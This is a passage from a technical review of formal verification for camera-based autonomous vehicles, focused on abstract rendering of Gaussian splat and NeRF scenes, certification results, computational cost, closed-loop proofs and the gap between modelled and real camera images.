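Even when the order is certain, the blending formula uses each effective opacity many times. The second sample's opacity determines its own contribution and also dims every sample behind it. If the bounds treat these uses separately, they allow the sample to be opaque when it adds its own colour and transparent when it lets through the colour of the samples behind it.

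Li and colleagues rearrange the sum so that each sample enters in a single step. Start behind the last sample with $p_{N+1} = 0$, then work towards the camera:

$$p_i = \alpha_i c_i + (1-\alpha_i)\,p_{i+1},\qquad C = p_1$$

Their example has five samples on one line of sight and a single colour channel, and each opacity is uncertain by ±0.1. The table shows the calculation from back to front.

| Sample | Colour | Effective opacity | Value from this sample backwards |
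|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.560 to 0.730 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.730 to 0.849 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.838 to 0.940 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.827 to 0.926 |

Each step mixes the sample's colour with the value behind it, so the extremes occur when $\alpha_i$ and $p_{i+1}$ are at the ends of their ranges. At sample 4, the lowest value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56. Since $p_{i+1}$ doesn't depend on $\alpha_i$, checking the four combinations of endpoints gives the exact range at every step, including the last, when the opacities vary independently.

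Li and colleagues report bounds of 0.826 and 0.926 for this method, compared with 0.780 and 1.029 for the original formula. Their 10,000 random samples ranged from 0.831 to 0.922. However, this method has to go through the samples one after another, while a computer can work on many terms of the original formula at once.

Samples on a NeRF's line of sight are always in the same order, so nested summation applies to every pose. For splats, it applies when the camera moves or rolls but not when it turns to the side, because turning can change the depth order of the Gaussians, and the calculation depends on that order. Li and colleagues give this as the reason their bounds are tighter for NeRFs than for splat scenes. Where the order of only a few pairs is uncertain, a verifier might recover some of the lost tightness by using nested summation for the splats whose order is certain and considering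 both orders for each remaining pair.

### What the approximability theorem promises

Li and colleagues call a function linearly over-approximable if, for any closed and bounded set of inputs and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there are piecewise linear functions $\ell$ and $u$ with

$$\ell(x) \le f(x) \le u(x)\quad\text{and}\quad u(x) - \ell(x) < \varepsilon$$

throughout the set. Every continuous function has this property, because it is almost flat on a small enough piece of its domain, and finitely many such pieces cover the whole set. Their theorem extends it to both renderers, once the three special methods have replaced the original operations. In practice, this means that the user can tighten the bounds by partitioning the pose range into smaller cells.

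Halving a cell often reduces the error a great deal. For the Gaussian between 10 and 12.5 m away, the tangent was 2 pixels too low at the far end. If the cell covers only 10 to 11.25 m, the error is 0.56 pixels. But halving a cell along all six pose coordinates produces 64 cells.

The theorem gives no cell size at which the bounds become useful. Even perfect bounds must contain every value the pixel takes within a cell, and fine detail makes that value change quickly. For example, an opaque Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 cm, 8 m from a camera with a focal length of 400 pixels, has a standard deviation of half a pixel in the image. Where its edge is steepest, the effective opacity changes by 0.1 when the camera turns by about 0.01 degrees. If a controller needed each pixel value bounded to within 0.1, a full circle would take around 30,000 cells, before allowing for looseness in the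 bounds. The definition also guarantees only that suitable linear functions exist. CROWN has to find them through a chain of operations, each of which adds some slack.

The theorem's guarantee has an exception for splats. The indicator is not continuous, and Li and colleagues handle this by splitting its input, the depth difference, at zero, where its value changes. That works for the indicator alone, but a verifier partitions poses, not depth differences. If the camera turns about one axis, each swap happens at a single angle, and a cell border can lie exactly there. If it can turn both sideways and up or down, the poses at which two splats swap generally form a curve in the two angles, which no finite number of flat-sided cells can follow exactly. The cells that straddle the curve keep the full jump in colour however small they are, so the theorem as stated doesn't hold for such turns.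 These cells take up less of the pose range as they shrink, but a proof must still succeed in them.

A NeRF with fixed samples has no such jumps if its networks are continuous. It can still vary rapidly, because its networks receive coordinates encoded as high-frequency waves to help them represent fine detail. A wave that repeats every centimetre takes all its values within a cell 1 cm wide, so bounds on that input are uninformative until the cells are much smaller.

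### What gets lost between the pixels

Like the interval images of mesh scenes, the abstract image lets each pixel vary independently. Suppose a white stripe one pixel wide moves from one pixel to the next. When it has moved a fraction $s$ of the way, the first pixel has the value $1 - s$ and the second has the value $s$, so they add up to 1. The abstract image lets each pixel take any value from 0 to 1, so it also includes images in which the stripe is missing or two pixels wide.

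The linear bounds inside the calculation contain more information than these final ranges. When the two pixels are expressed in terms of $s$, they still add up to exactly 1. A verifier could substitute such bounds into the bounds on the controller, which would also keep each command tied to its pose, as in the centreline example. For a pose with six coordinates, this would require storing 14 numbers per colour value instead of two. Li and colleagues list the missing correlations between pixels as a limitation of their method, and in the March version they suggest symbolic representations as future work.

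## What has been certified in reconstructed scenes, and at what cost

Li and colleagues tested abstract rendering by measuring how tight the abstract images are, then passing them to a classifier, a pose estimator and an object detector. The scenes range from a Lego bulldozer on an empty background, with 43,543 Gaussians, to an airport with 617,371. All the computations ran on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

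### How tight the abstract images are

The pixel gap measures how much a pixel's colour can vary within its bounds. It is the length of the vector of differences between the upper and lower bounds on red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 means the pixel can have only one colour. The largest possible gap, √3 (about 1.73), means all three channels can take any value.

For comparison, Li and colleagues divided each pose range into hundreds or thousands of cells, rendered 50 images from each cell and recorded the lowest and highest colours. Sampling can miss extremes, so the true gap between the lowest and highest colours lies between the sampled gap and the computed one. The table shows the mean gap over all pixels for most of their tests.

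| Scene | Camera movement | Image size | Splats | NeRF | Sampling | Time for splats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego | 0.1 rad yaw | 80 × 80 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 22 min |
| Chair | 0.1 rad yaw | 50 × 50 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 17 min |
| Drums | 0.1 m | 50 × 50 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 5 min |
| Pine trees | 2 m | 72 × 72 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 4 min |
| Pine trees | 10 m | 72 × 72 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 24 min |
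| Airport | 0.03 rad roll | 160 × 160 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 30 min |
| Garden | 0.5 m | 100 × 100 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 20 min |

For the Lego splat scene, the mean gap of 0.51 corresponds to a gap of 29% of the scale in every channel, compared with 13% for the sampled images. The gap on the bulldozer must be larger, because the empty background lowers the mean.

The maximum gap is 1.73 for Lego, the chair and the pine trees in both kinds of scene, so at least one pixel in each of these abstract images is practically unconstrained. For the chair, this reflects real variation. Sampling alone found a gap of 1.72, since a pixel can go from nearly black to nearly white when an edge passes over it. For the pine trees, sampling found a gap of only 1.37, which suggests that some of the gap comes from loose bounds.

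Li and colleagues' results don't support, in general, the error bound they report, which is "up to 3% over-approximation error" compared with sampling in the paper's abstract and "no more than 3%" on the project page. For Lego, the computed mean gap is 2.3 times the sampled one with splats and 1.8 times with the NeRF. Dividing the difference between the two gaps by the largest possible gap gives much smaller errors, but they are still 17% and 10%. On that generous measure, only three of the 18 results for camera movement are within 3%, all of them for NeRFs, and the worst is 21%.

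The NeRF bounds are tighter than the splat bounds in every test. Li and colleagues explain this by noting that turning the camera can reorder the splats, but that cannot explain seven of the nine tests, in which the camera only moved or rolled. Another possible explanation is that their program uses pairwise comparisons even when the order is fixed. The splat and NeRF versions of a scene are also separate reconstructions and may not vary by the same amount, although the paper gives one sampled figure for both.

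Changes to the scene itself can be easier to bound. When the hue of the whole Drums scene varied by 0.2, the mean gap was 0.63, almost the same as the 0.62 from sampling. When the Gaussians of two pine trees moved by 0.1, the mean gap was 0.27, compared with 0.11 from sampling.

### Classifying an object from every side

The first network is a ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The camera circles an airplane, a car or a truck at a fixed distance and height. Li and colleagues divide the circle into equal cells, compute an abstract image for each cell and use CROWN to bound the classifier's scores on it. They certify a cell if the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class.

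In the airplane splat scene, 74.5% of the cells were certified, and sampling found no errors in 96.0%. For the truck, the figures were 31.9% and 71.8%. An error found by sampling proves that the cell contains one, so each cell is either certified, known to contain an error, or undecided.

| Scene | Certified | Error found | Undecided | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 74.5% | 4.0% | 21.5% | 62,832 | 19 h |
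| Car, splats | 76.7% | 3.7% | 19.6% | 62,832 | 15 h |
| Truck, splats | 31.9% | 28.2% | 39.9% | 62,832 | 16 h |
| Airplane, NeRF | 22.8% | 74.4% | 2.8% | 3,142 | 1.6 h |
| Car, NeRF | 42.1% | 24.1% | 33.8% | 3,142 | 2 h |

An uncertified cell may contain a real error or just have loose bounds. Li and colleagues colour both cases red in their published maps. In the airplane splat scene, sampling found an error in fewer than one in six red cells.

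A safety proof has to treat an undecided cell as a failure, because the classifier might return any label there. A drone that circles the airplane passes through every cell, so certifying 74.5% of them doesn't establish that its flight is safe. The certificates help only if the vehicle can stay inside certified cells, or if the rest of the system tolerates wrong labels elsewhere.

The figure for the NeRF airplane is low mostly because the classifier made errors. The camera was 40 m from the airplane and 36 m above it, looking down at about 64 degrees, and CIFAR-10 probably contains few airplanes seen from that angle. Li and colleagues certified 89% of the cells in which sampling found no error, a higher share than in any other scene.

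### Estimating poses and detecting objects

The pose estimator is GateNet, a network originally built to find the gates on a drone-racing course. Li and colleagues retrained it on the airplane and truck. They certify a cell if the position error stays within 20% of the true value for every view. The detector is a version of YOLO, which draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. A cell passes if a box's score stays above a threshold throughout the cell, even if the box is in the wrong place. In both tests the camera moves along a straight line.

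| Scene | Pose: certified | Pose: correct by sampling | Detection: certified | Detection: correct by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 23.3% | 52.4% | 51.4% | 81.5% |
| Truck, splats | 22.2% | 37.6% | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| Airplane, NeRF | 37.2% | 46.7% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Truck, NeRF | 70.0% | 75.1% | 71.0% | 100% |

The detection results for splats and NeRFs are not comparable, because the threshold was about 0.45 for splats and 0.12 for NeRFs. It is also unclear whether the 20% pose tolerance applies to the distance from the object or to each coordinate separately. The splat airplane was 174 m away and the camera's range was 6 m. If the tolerance applies to distance, it was about 35 m, and an estimator that always returned the middle of the range would have passed in every cell. GateNet passed the sampling test in about half of them. If the tolerance applies to each coordinate,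 it is much stricter wherever a coordinate is near zero.

### The price of another degree of freedom

Dividing a circle into 62,832 cells makes each one 0.0001 radians wide, or about 0.006 degrees. Each cell spans 4 mm of camera travel at a radius of 40 m, and 0.4 mm at the truck's radius of 4 m. The airplane run took 1,140 minutes, or about 1.1 seconds per cell, and covered a single degree of freedom.

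The image changes too slowly to require such small cells. If the airplane fills an image of 32 by 32 pixels, moving the camera across one cell shifts each point on the airplane by at most about 0.002 pixels. If the cells were large enough for points to shift by a tenth of a pixel, only about 1,000 would be needed. The small cells therefore mainly compensate for loose bounds, except where splats swap depth order.

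Suppose the camera's height can also vary by 1 m, in steps of 4 mm. Each cell of the circle then becomes 250 cells. Letting the distance vary by 1 m multiplies the count by 250 again, to 62,500. At 1.1 seconds per cell, the airplane scene would require about 19 hours of computation for each original cell.

| What varies | Cells | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the circle | 62,832 | 19 hours |
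| Position and height | 15.7 million | 198 days |
| Position, height and distance | 3.9 billion | 136 years |

A thousand processors could finish the last case in about 50 days, but the camera's three rotation angles would still be fixed relative to the airplane. The estimate also assumes the bounds stay equally tight when three quantities vary within a cell instead of one.

The NeRF runs used cells 20 times as wide in angle, and each cell took about 2 seconds. For the NeRF airplane, a cell covers about 3.5 cm of camera travel. By the same calculation, three degrees of freedom would take about two months on one processor.

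### From single images to a closed loop

All these certificates concern single images. Li and colleagues call their system an "open loop vision pipeline" and leave the certification of visual control to future work. A closed-loop proof would require rendering the scene at every step from all the poses that the dynamics and the previous commands allow.

Small cells also tie each command more closely to the position that produced it. Suppose a vehicle is between 0 and 100 mm to the left of its path, and its controller corrects 40% of the offset after each image. The next offset is then between 0 and 60 mm. An interval image of the whole range gives commands between 0 and 40 mm but doesn't record which command goes with which position, so the computed next range is −40 to 100 mm, wider than the first. With 25 cells of 4 mm each, the computed range is −1.6 to 61.6 mm, close to the true range.

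That calculation assumes exact bounds on the images and the network. Looseness in either widens the command range in every cell. In the example, the set of offsets still shrinks if the looseness adds less than 18 mm at each end. A controller that receives many images per second corrects much less after each one. If it corrects 2% of the offset each time, looseness of 0.9 mm at each end cancels the correction. Growth also compounds, so a set that gets 5% wider at every step is about 130 times as wide after 100 steps.

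Repeated rendering is also slow. If a drone's position is uncertain by 10 cm in each of three directions, the set of possible positions divides into 15,625 cells of 4 mm. At the speed of the airplane run, they would take 4.7 hours per image, or 20 days for a ten-second flight with ten images a second. The verifier could save some of this time by storing the result for each cell, since the scene doesn't change and successive sets often overlap.

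Closed-loop proofs with learned renderers give an idea of how much less computation the camera model has to use. Geng and colleagues bounded 20 steps of a braking car with 96 by 96 pixel images in under 2 seconds per starting box. The boxes covered 2 to 20 cm of distance. Backward CROWN narrowed the range of the car's safety margin by a factor of 2.7 but took 98 seconds. Most of the remaining looseness in the bounds came from the vision part rather than the dynamics.

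Akinwande and colleagues followed a braking car for up to 238 steps, with images of 32 by 32 pixels. The greyscale version took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on cells that the previous verifier had left undecided. The colour version has so far used 550 of the roughly 3,600 GPU-hours they estimate it would take to finish. Their colour renderer has 29,000 parameters, while the airplane splat scene has about 670,000 (51,316 Gaussians with 13 numbers each).

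Large controllers are also hard to verify, because bounds usually become too loose to be useful as they pass through a big visual encoder, the part of the network that condenses an image into a short list of features. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* avoids this by measuring how much the encoder's output changes when the camera moves, then propagating sets only through the small network that follows it. Its guarantee is probabilistic, so it doesn't cover every pose in the range.

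### Splitting the proof in two

Assume-guarantee reasoning could keep the renderer out of the step-by-step computation, as the error bounds do for flat markings. The first half of the proof shows that the vehicle is safe if the pose estimates are accurate enough, and the second half shows that they are. The GateNet certificates could serve as the second half, but they hold in only 22% to 70% of the cells, so the first half would also have to show that the vehicle never leaves those cells.

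In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use recorded runs to model the errors of a vision network. Their main example is a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, with a network that estimates the car's position from images. They divide position and velocity into 1,073 cells and the estimation error into 11 bins, count how often each error occurs in each cell, and put a confidence interval around each frequency. A model checker then computes the lowest probability of success consistent with those intervals.

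They then test whether the model still fits in a new environment, for example under different visual conditions. Using fresh data, they calculate for each cell the probability that the new error frequencies lie within the old intervals. This gives a level of confidence that the model fits, and a minimum probability that the car succeeds if it does.

The confidence in this statement depends on how the cells are combined. Peper and colleagues recommend taking the median over all cells, because cells with little data would otherwise dominate. But the model checker's result holds only if the intervals hold in every cell. If each of the 1,073 cells independently had a 99% chance of fitting, the chance that all of them fit would be about 0.002%. The median can indicate that an environment has changed, but it does not measure the confidence in the safety statement.

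### How closed-loop systems use splat scenes now

No published proof appears to cover a closed loop in which the controller receives images rendered from a splat scene or a NeRF. Researchers use splat scenes in closed-loop systems mainly to simulate robots and represent obstacles.

*GSWorld* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) combines splat rendering with a physics engine, so a robot's controller can repeatedly receive photorealistic images and act on them. This simulation is useful for training controllers and comparing them under identical conditions, but it does not prove how they will behave.

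Safety filters come with proofs, but the proofs are about geometry rather than images. These filters use a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the vehicle is safe, and change any command that would let that quantity fall below zero. For example, if the quantity is the distance to a wall, the filter can limit the approach speed in metres per second to the distance in metres. A drone can then approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m from the wall, but only 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away, so it never hits the wall.

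*Perception-Integrated Safety Critical Control via Analytic Collision Cone Barrier Functions* (Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter, 2025) turns each splat into a cone of velocities that lead to a collision, so the filter can act before the robot gets close. In a synthetic scene with about 170,000 splats, planning took a third as long as with an existing planner. *FastBridge* (2026) treats a quadrotor's flight as collision-free if the vehicle's position stays outside every splat's ellipsoid. *Conflict-Aware Active Perception and Control in 3D Gaussian Splatting Fields* (2026) adds the goal of keeping a useful view, and relaxes it whenever it conflicts with safety.

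Because these filters can override any dangerous command, they don't need bounds on what the camera sees or how a network responds to it. But they need the vehicle's position, and if that comes from a camera, the perception error must still be bounded. They guarantee only that the vehicle avoids obstacles, while a proof about the controller could show that the vehicle reaches its destination.

In *TAIL-Safe* (2026), a robot's controller and safety monitor both receive rendered images during real operation. The images come from a splat scene that the system builds in about 20 minutes, then updates ten times a second with object positions tracked by the robot's wrist camera. The monitor's score has a Lipschitz constant of 2.31, but this was estimated from samples and can be too low, so it doesn't prove that small rendering errors are harmless. Bounds from abstract rendering would suit this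 system unusually well because they would describe the images that the controller receives. A proof using them would have to allow for errors in the tracked positions of the objects and the camera.

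## What separates the modelled scene from the real camera image

A sound proof covers the images in its model, but most vehicles steer by images from a real camera. The two can differ because the verifier's formula may not match the renderer's code, the scene model may not match the world, and a real camera is not an ideal pinhole. Extending the proof to the vehicle requires a bound on the combined difference.

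### Formula and renderer code

Software fits a splat scene to photographs using a particular renderer. If a verifier analyses a simpler rendering formula, its images may match the photographs less well. Li and colleagues, for example, give each Gaussian one fixed colour and leave out the renderer's shortcuts.

The difference between the rendering formula and the code that implements it is the easiest to bound, because engineers can read both. Skipping a splat changes a colour value by at most the splat's effective opacity, so skipping ten splats with opacities below 1/255 changes it by less than 0.04. If the renderer stops blending when only 1% of the light from behind gets through, the splats it ignores could change the pixel by at most 0.01. Storing the image with 8 bits per colour adds a rounding error of at most 0.002. The verifier can widen its bounds by these amounts. Colour that depends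 on the viewing direction is harder to bound, but standard splat scenes store it as polynomials in that direction, which linear bounds can enclose.

Rounding inside the verifier can also cause errors. When a simulated run ends in an unsafe state, Akinwande and colleagues repeat the calculation in higher-precision arithmetic, which protects against false alarms. The computed bounds would also have to allow for rounding to protect against false proofs.

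### Scene model and world

Li and colleagues state that their analysis is correct only if the reconstructed scene accurately represents reality. A van that parks on the runway after the photographer has left appears in none of the verifier's images. Surfaces in the reconstruction can also be in the wrong place. With a focal length of 400 pixels, a post 20 m away that is 5 cm out of position appears one pixel from where it should. The scene also keeps the light and shadows of the day it was photographed.

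Wilson, Almeida and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modeling Uncertainty in 3D Gaussian Splatting through Continuous Semantic Splatting* that splat scenes can fail without warning. Renderings can be poor where the photographs didn't show a surface or showed it from a very different angle. This is a problem for a safety proof because photographs of a runway approach will mostly come from normal approaches, while the proof also has to cover an aircraft that has drifted off course.

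### Pinhole and real camera

A real camera has a lens that bends straight lines and a shutter that takes time to expose each image. The table shows how far some typical errors move a point that should appear 200 pixels right of the image centre, again with a focal length of 400 pixels.

| Difference from the model | Movement in the image |
|---|---|
| Focal length 1% longer than assumed | 2 pixels |
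| Camera mounted 0.5° off to the side | 4.4 pixels |
| Lens distortion that pulls points inwards by $0.1r^2$ of their distance from the centre | 5 pixels |
| Vehicle turning at 10° per second during a 10 ms exposure | smear of 0.9 pixels |

In the distortion formula, $r$ is the point's distance from the image centre divided by the focal length, here 0.5. Calibration can remove most of the first three errors, but some error always remains. The rendered and real corners of the road sign, for example, were up to three pixels apart. Exposure changes colours rather than positions. If the camera collects 20% more light than the model assumes, a pixel value of 0.5 becomes 0.6.

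### The condition for carrying a proof over

Let $\hat C(x)$ be the modelled image at pose $x$, and let $C(x,w)$ be the real image under conditions $w$, such as the weather and the exposure. Suppose that every pixel value $j$ satisfies

$$|C_j(x,w) - \hat C_j(x)| \le e_j$$

for every pose and every condition that the proof should cover. If the abstract image bounds the modelled value between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the real value lies between $l_j - e_j$ and $u_j + e_j$. For example, a range of 0.40 to 0.55 with an error bound of 0.05 becomes 0.35 to 0.60. The verifier passes these wider ranges to the network. If the resulting commands still keep the vehicle safe, the proof holds for the real camera, provided that the model of the vehicle's motion is also right.

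In a closed loop, a wider set of possible images leads to more possible commands, and so to more possible poses. The error bound has to hold at all of these poses, including ones the vehicle would never reach with the modelled camera.

The margin on each pixel has to be small. In tests by Kouvaros and colleagues, independent pixel changes of 0.001 produced counterexamples, while most images were robust to a uniform brightness shift 50 times as large. It is therefore better to model an error by its cause, with one variable for the whole image, and to use pixel margins only for the error that remains unexplained.

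This matters even more for errors in position, because a white line that is only one pixel out of place needs an error bound of 1 along its edges. The verifier can avoid such a large bound by moving the line as a whole, either by letting the focal length range from 396 to 404 pixels or by widening the range of yaw angles by half a degree to allow for imprecise mounting. Ladner and colleagues already include uncertain camera parameters for flat markings.

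### Why quality scores do not supply the bound

Researchers usually judge a reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares rendered images with reference images from the same poses. For colours on a scale from 0 to 1, it is the root-mean-square error (RMSE) expressed in decibels:

$$\text{RMSE} = 10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}$$

The airport splat scene of Li and colleagues scores 18.83 dB, equivalent to an error of 0.114, or 29 grey levels out of 255. The table lists the converted scores for five of their nine scenes.

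| Scene | PSNR, splats | Error in grey levels | PSNR, NeRF | Error in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 31.06 dB | 7 | 22.41 dB | 19 |
| Airplane | 28.05 dB | 10 | 22.89 dB | 18 |
| Truck | 24.70 dB | 15 | 23.53 dB | 17 |
| Airport | 18.83 dB | 29 | 20.83 dB | 23 |
| Garden | 18.74 dB | 29 | 22.15 dB | 20 |

The pine trees come from a synthetic street, so their score includes no errors from a real camera. The garden is the only scene that Li and colleagues describe as real-world, and its splat version has the lowest PSNR of all nine. Its structural similarity is only 0.37. This measures how well local patterns of light and dark agree, and identical images score 1.

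A PSNR is an average, so it puts no useful limit on the worst pixel. In a 160 by 160 pixel image, an error of 0.114 could mean that every pixel is off by 29 grey levels, or that 335 pixels are completely wrong, black instead of white, and all the others are perfect. Those 335 pixels would fill an 18 by 18 square, enough to hide a vehicle on the runway. Even the pine trees' score would allow four completely wrong pixels in a 72 by 72 image.

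The score does rule out a small margin, because the largest error in a set of images is at least as large as the root-mean-square error. For the airport, some pixel therefore needs an error bound of at least 0.114. Widening every colour range by 0.114 on both sides would raise the mean pixel gap in the roll test from 0.59 to as much as 0.99, out of a possible 1.73.

The NeRFs' bounds may be tighter partly because the NeRFs miss detail. In seven of the nine scenes, the splat version scores better than the NeRF on similarity to the reference images, and a blurred reconstruction is easier to bound because it changes less when the camera moves.

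### Estimating where a reconstruction is wrong

Ewen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *These Magic Moments*, estimate the error of each pixel from the blending formula itself. They treat the weight $w_i$ with which splat or sample $i$ contributes to a pixel as the probability that the line of sight ends there. The rendered colour is then the average of the colours $c_i$, and the same weights give a variance:

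$$\text{Var} = \sum_i w_i c_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i w_i c_i\Big)^2$$

If a pixel's value is an average with 80% of the weight on a surface with value 0.9 and 20% on one behind it with value 0.1, the rendered value is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.32. If both surfaces have the value 0.9, the standard deviation is zero.

On three collections of scenes, this variance correlated with the actual colour error at 0.72 to 0.89, compared with 0.48 to 0.58 for an earlier method based on the uncertainty of the Gaussians' parameters. The variance takes 2 to 20 milliseconds per image to calculate and was useful for choosing where to take the next photograph.

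The variance can't replace an error bound, however, because it measures how much the colours of surfaces along one line of sight differ from each other, not how much they differ from the real scene. If the reconstruction shows solid grey asphalt where a grey-green van now stands, every contributing splat has the same colour and the variance is zero.

Wilson and colleagues attach categories such as "road" or "tree" to the Gaussians. A segmentation network labels the pixels of each photograph, and each Gaussian collects these labels as votes, weighted by how much it contributed to the pixel. Gaussians with few or conflicting votes are uncertain, and a modified renderer uses their uncertainty to compute one for each pixel. Pixel uncertainty is high at blurs and gaps in badly reconstructed views. But if the segmentation network makes the same mistake in every photograph, the votes agree and the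 uncertainty is low.

A verifier could use either estimate to refuse certificates at poses where the modelled scene looks unreliable. A guaranteed margin would require a proven relation between estimated and actual error, which neither group provides. Mitra and colleagues describe a safety filter that uses a NeRF to predict the next camera image. Its developers also leave bounds on the reconstruction error to future work.

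### Letting the scene vary inside the proof

Some differences between scene and world are predictable enough to include in the model. When Li and colleagues let the opacity of two pine trees vary by 0.2, the mean gap between the pixel bounds was 0.59, compared with 0.27 from sampling. When they let the colour saturation of the Drums scene vary by 0.5, the gap was 0.96, compared with 0.88 from sampling. Almost all of the saturation gap is real variation, so better bounds would hardly reduce it, and a controller that has to work over that range must be insensitive to saturation.

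Varying the objects already in the scene model doesn't account for objects missing from it. A verifier could add a van to the scene as a group of Gaussians and let their shared opacity range from 0 to 1, so the proof covers the scene with and without the van. But someone would have to specify what the van looks like and where it might stand.

In the learned renderer of Akinwande and colleagues, the vehicle's state determines the geometry, while extra inputs for lighting and similar conditions rescale and shift the colour channels of the image and the channels of the last layer before it. Each of these inputs is a physical quantity with a known range. During training, the conditions vary between runs but stay constant within each one. The proof lets them change independently at every time step, so its bounds are sound but looser than necessary, because they also cover lighting that flickers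 20 times a second.

A geometric renderer could handle exposure similarly, by multiplying the whole image by an uncertain gain and adding an uncertain offset. Standard linear bounds exist for the product of two bounded quantities. A single gain and offset would not be enough for a moving shadow, because it changes different pixels at different times of day. For isolated errors such as sensor noise, a verifier can allow a limited number of wrong pixels, as in the pose estimators for flat markings.

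### Statistical bounds on the mismatch

The gap can also be measured by comparing the vehicle's trajectories instead of the images. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do this for a learned renderer in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*. For each random starting state, they run the system once with its actual camera images and once with the learned ones, and record the largest distance between the two trajectories. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that doesn't assume any shape for the error distribution, turns these distances into a bound. With 99 starting states and a confidence of 95%, the bound is the 95th smallest distance. A new run from the same distribution of starting states stays within it with a probability of at least 95%.

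Widening the model's reachable set by this distance extends the result to the actual system. Each run counts as one sample, so the 95% applies to a whole trajectory rather than a single image, and the risk doesn't add up over time. The table shows results for three standard control tasks. The last two columns give the share of successful starting cells that the verifier could prove successful.

| Task | Goal after 20 steps | 95% bound on the deviation | Proved without the bound | Proved with the bound |
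|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Pole within 0.21 rad of upright | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Mountain car | Position at least 0.5 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | Angle within 0.15 rad of upright | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

For the cart and pole, the bound takes up 44% of the permitted angle, so the modelled pole has to end within 0.12 rad of upright. Geng and colleagues attribute the large drop to the system's sensitivity, since small errors in the image quickly grow into large errors in the trajectory. They also trained the renderer so that the controller would issue the same commands from its images as from real ones, in addition to matching the pixels. This reduced the bound from 0.111 to 0.093. With an older type of image generator, the bound was 1.472, far wider than the goal itself.

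The guarantee holds on average over all starting states, not for each cell, so the 5% of runs that exceed the bound could all begin in the same few cells. For the cart and pole, at most 13% of the cells are certified, so in the worst case more than a third of the runs that start in them would exceed the bound.

The "actual camera" in these tests is the simulator's own renderer, so the tests can include as many runs as needed. With a real vehicle, a bound at 95% confidence needs at least 19 runs, and one at 99.9% needs at least 999, all under the conditions the guarantee should cover. In the later version of the paper, which adds the action-guided splitting, Geng and colleagues certify only the modelled system and leave this statistical transfer to future work.

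Mitra and colleagues describe a model that combines both kinds. It starts from a model of perfect perception and adds noise, such as image blur, learned from real data. Its developers plan to include a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound on the modelling error, which would limit, with high confidence, how often the noise model can be wrong.

### Geometric against learned camera models

Critics of geometric models argue that a proof based on constant-image regions covers only one scene, in one light, through one camera. Mitra and colleagues note that the runway network is specific to its environment and must be remodelled for another. AirVerif keeps the camera and mesh separate, so engineers can replace either, but they must then rerun the proof. Purely statistical models of perception errors, like that of Peper and colleagues, need no camera model and include whatever weather and lens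 errors their data contain, but their results hold only while the vehicle operates in conditions similar to those in the data.

Geng and colleagues agree with Cai and colleagues that geometric models do not extend to complex scenes, and consider such models useful only in structured settings such as lane keeping and landing. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, but they value verification with generated images as a form of analysis beyond simulation and testing.

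Santa Cruz and Shoukry's reply that abstractions checked only on samples carry no formal guarantee also applies to the learned renderer of Akinwande and colleagues. The renderer reproduces unseen frames of the colour braking scene with an error of 0.118, compared with 0.191 for a generator 130 times as large. But those frames come from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee relates their renderer to the camera it replaces.

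Reconstructed scenes largely address the complaint about complexity. Nobody has to describe a garden triangle by triangle, and Li and colleagues computed bounds for one with 524,407 Gaussians. Reconstruction does less to address the complaint about single scenes. Taking new photographs is less work than building a new model by hand, but each scene still needs its own proof and shows one place on one day.

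Researchers check reconstructions on a limited number of views, a weakness that defenders of geometric models criticise in learned generators. The reconstructed scene can therefore still be wrong even if the renderer uses an exact pinhole formula.

Like other geometric models, reconstructions let engineers check some errors directly. If a laser survey showed that every reconstructed surface near the runway was within 5 cm of its true position, the verifier could let the Gaussians move by up to 5 cm, and the proof would cover the remaining error in shape. This check isn't possible for a learned generator, which has no surfaces to measure. Colours are harder to check in either kind of model because they change with the light, so a survey on one day doesn't limit what the camera will record on another.
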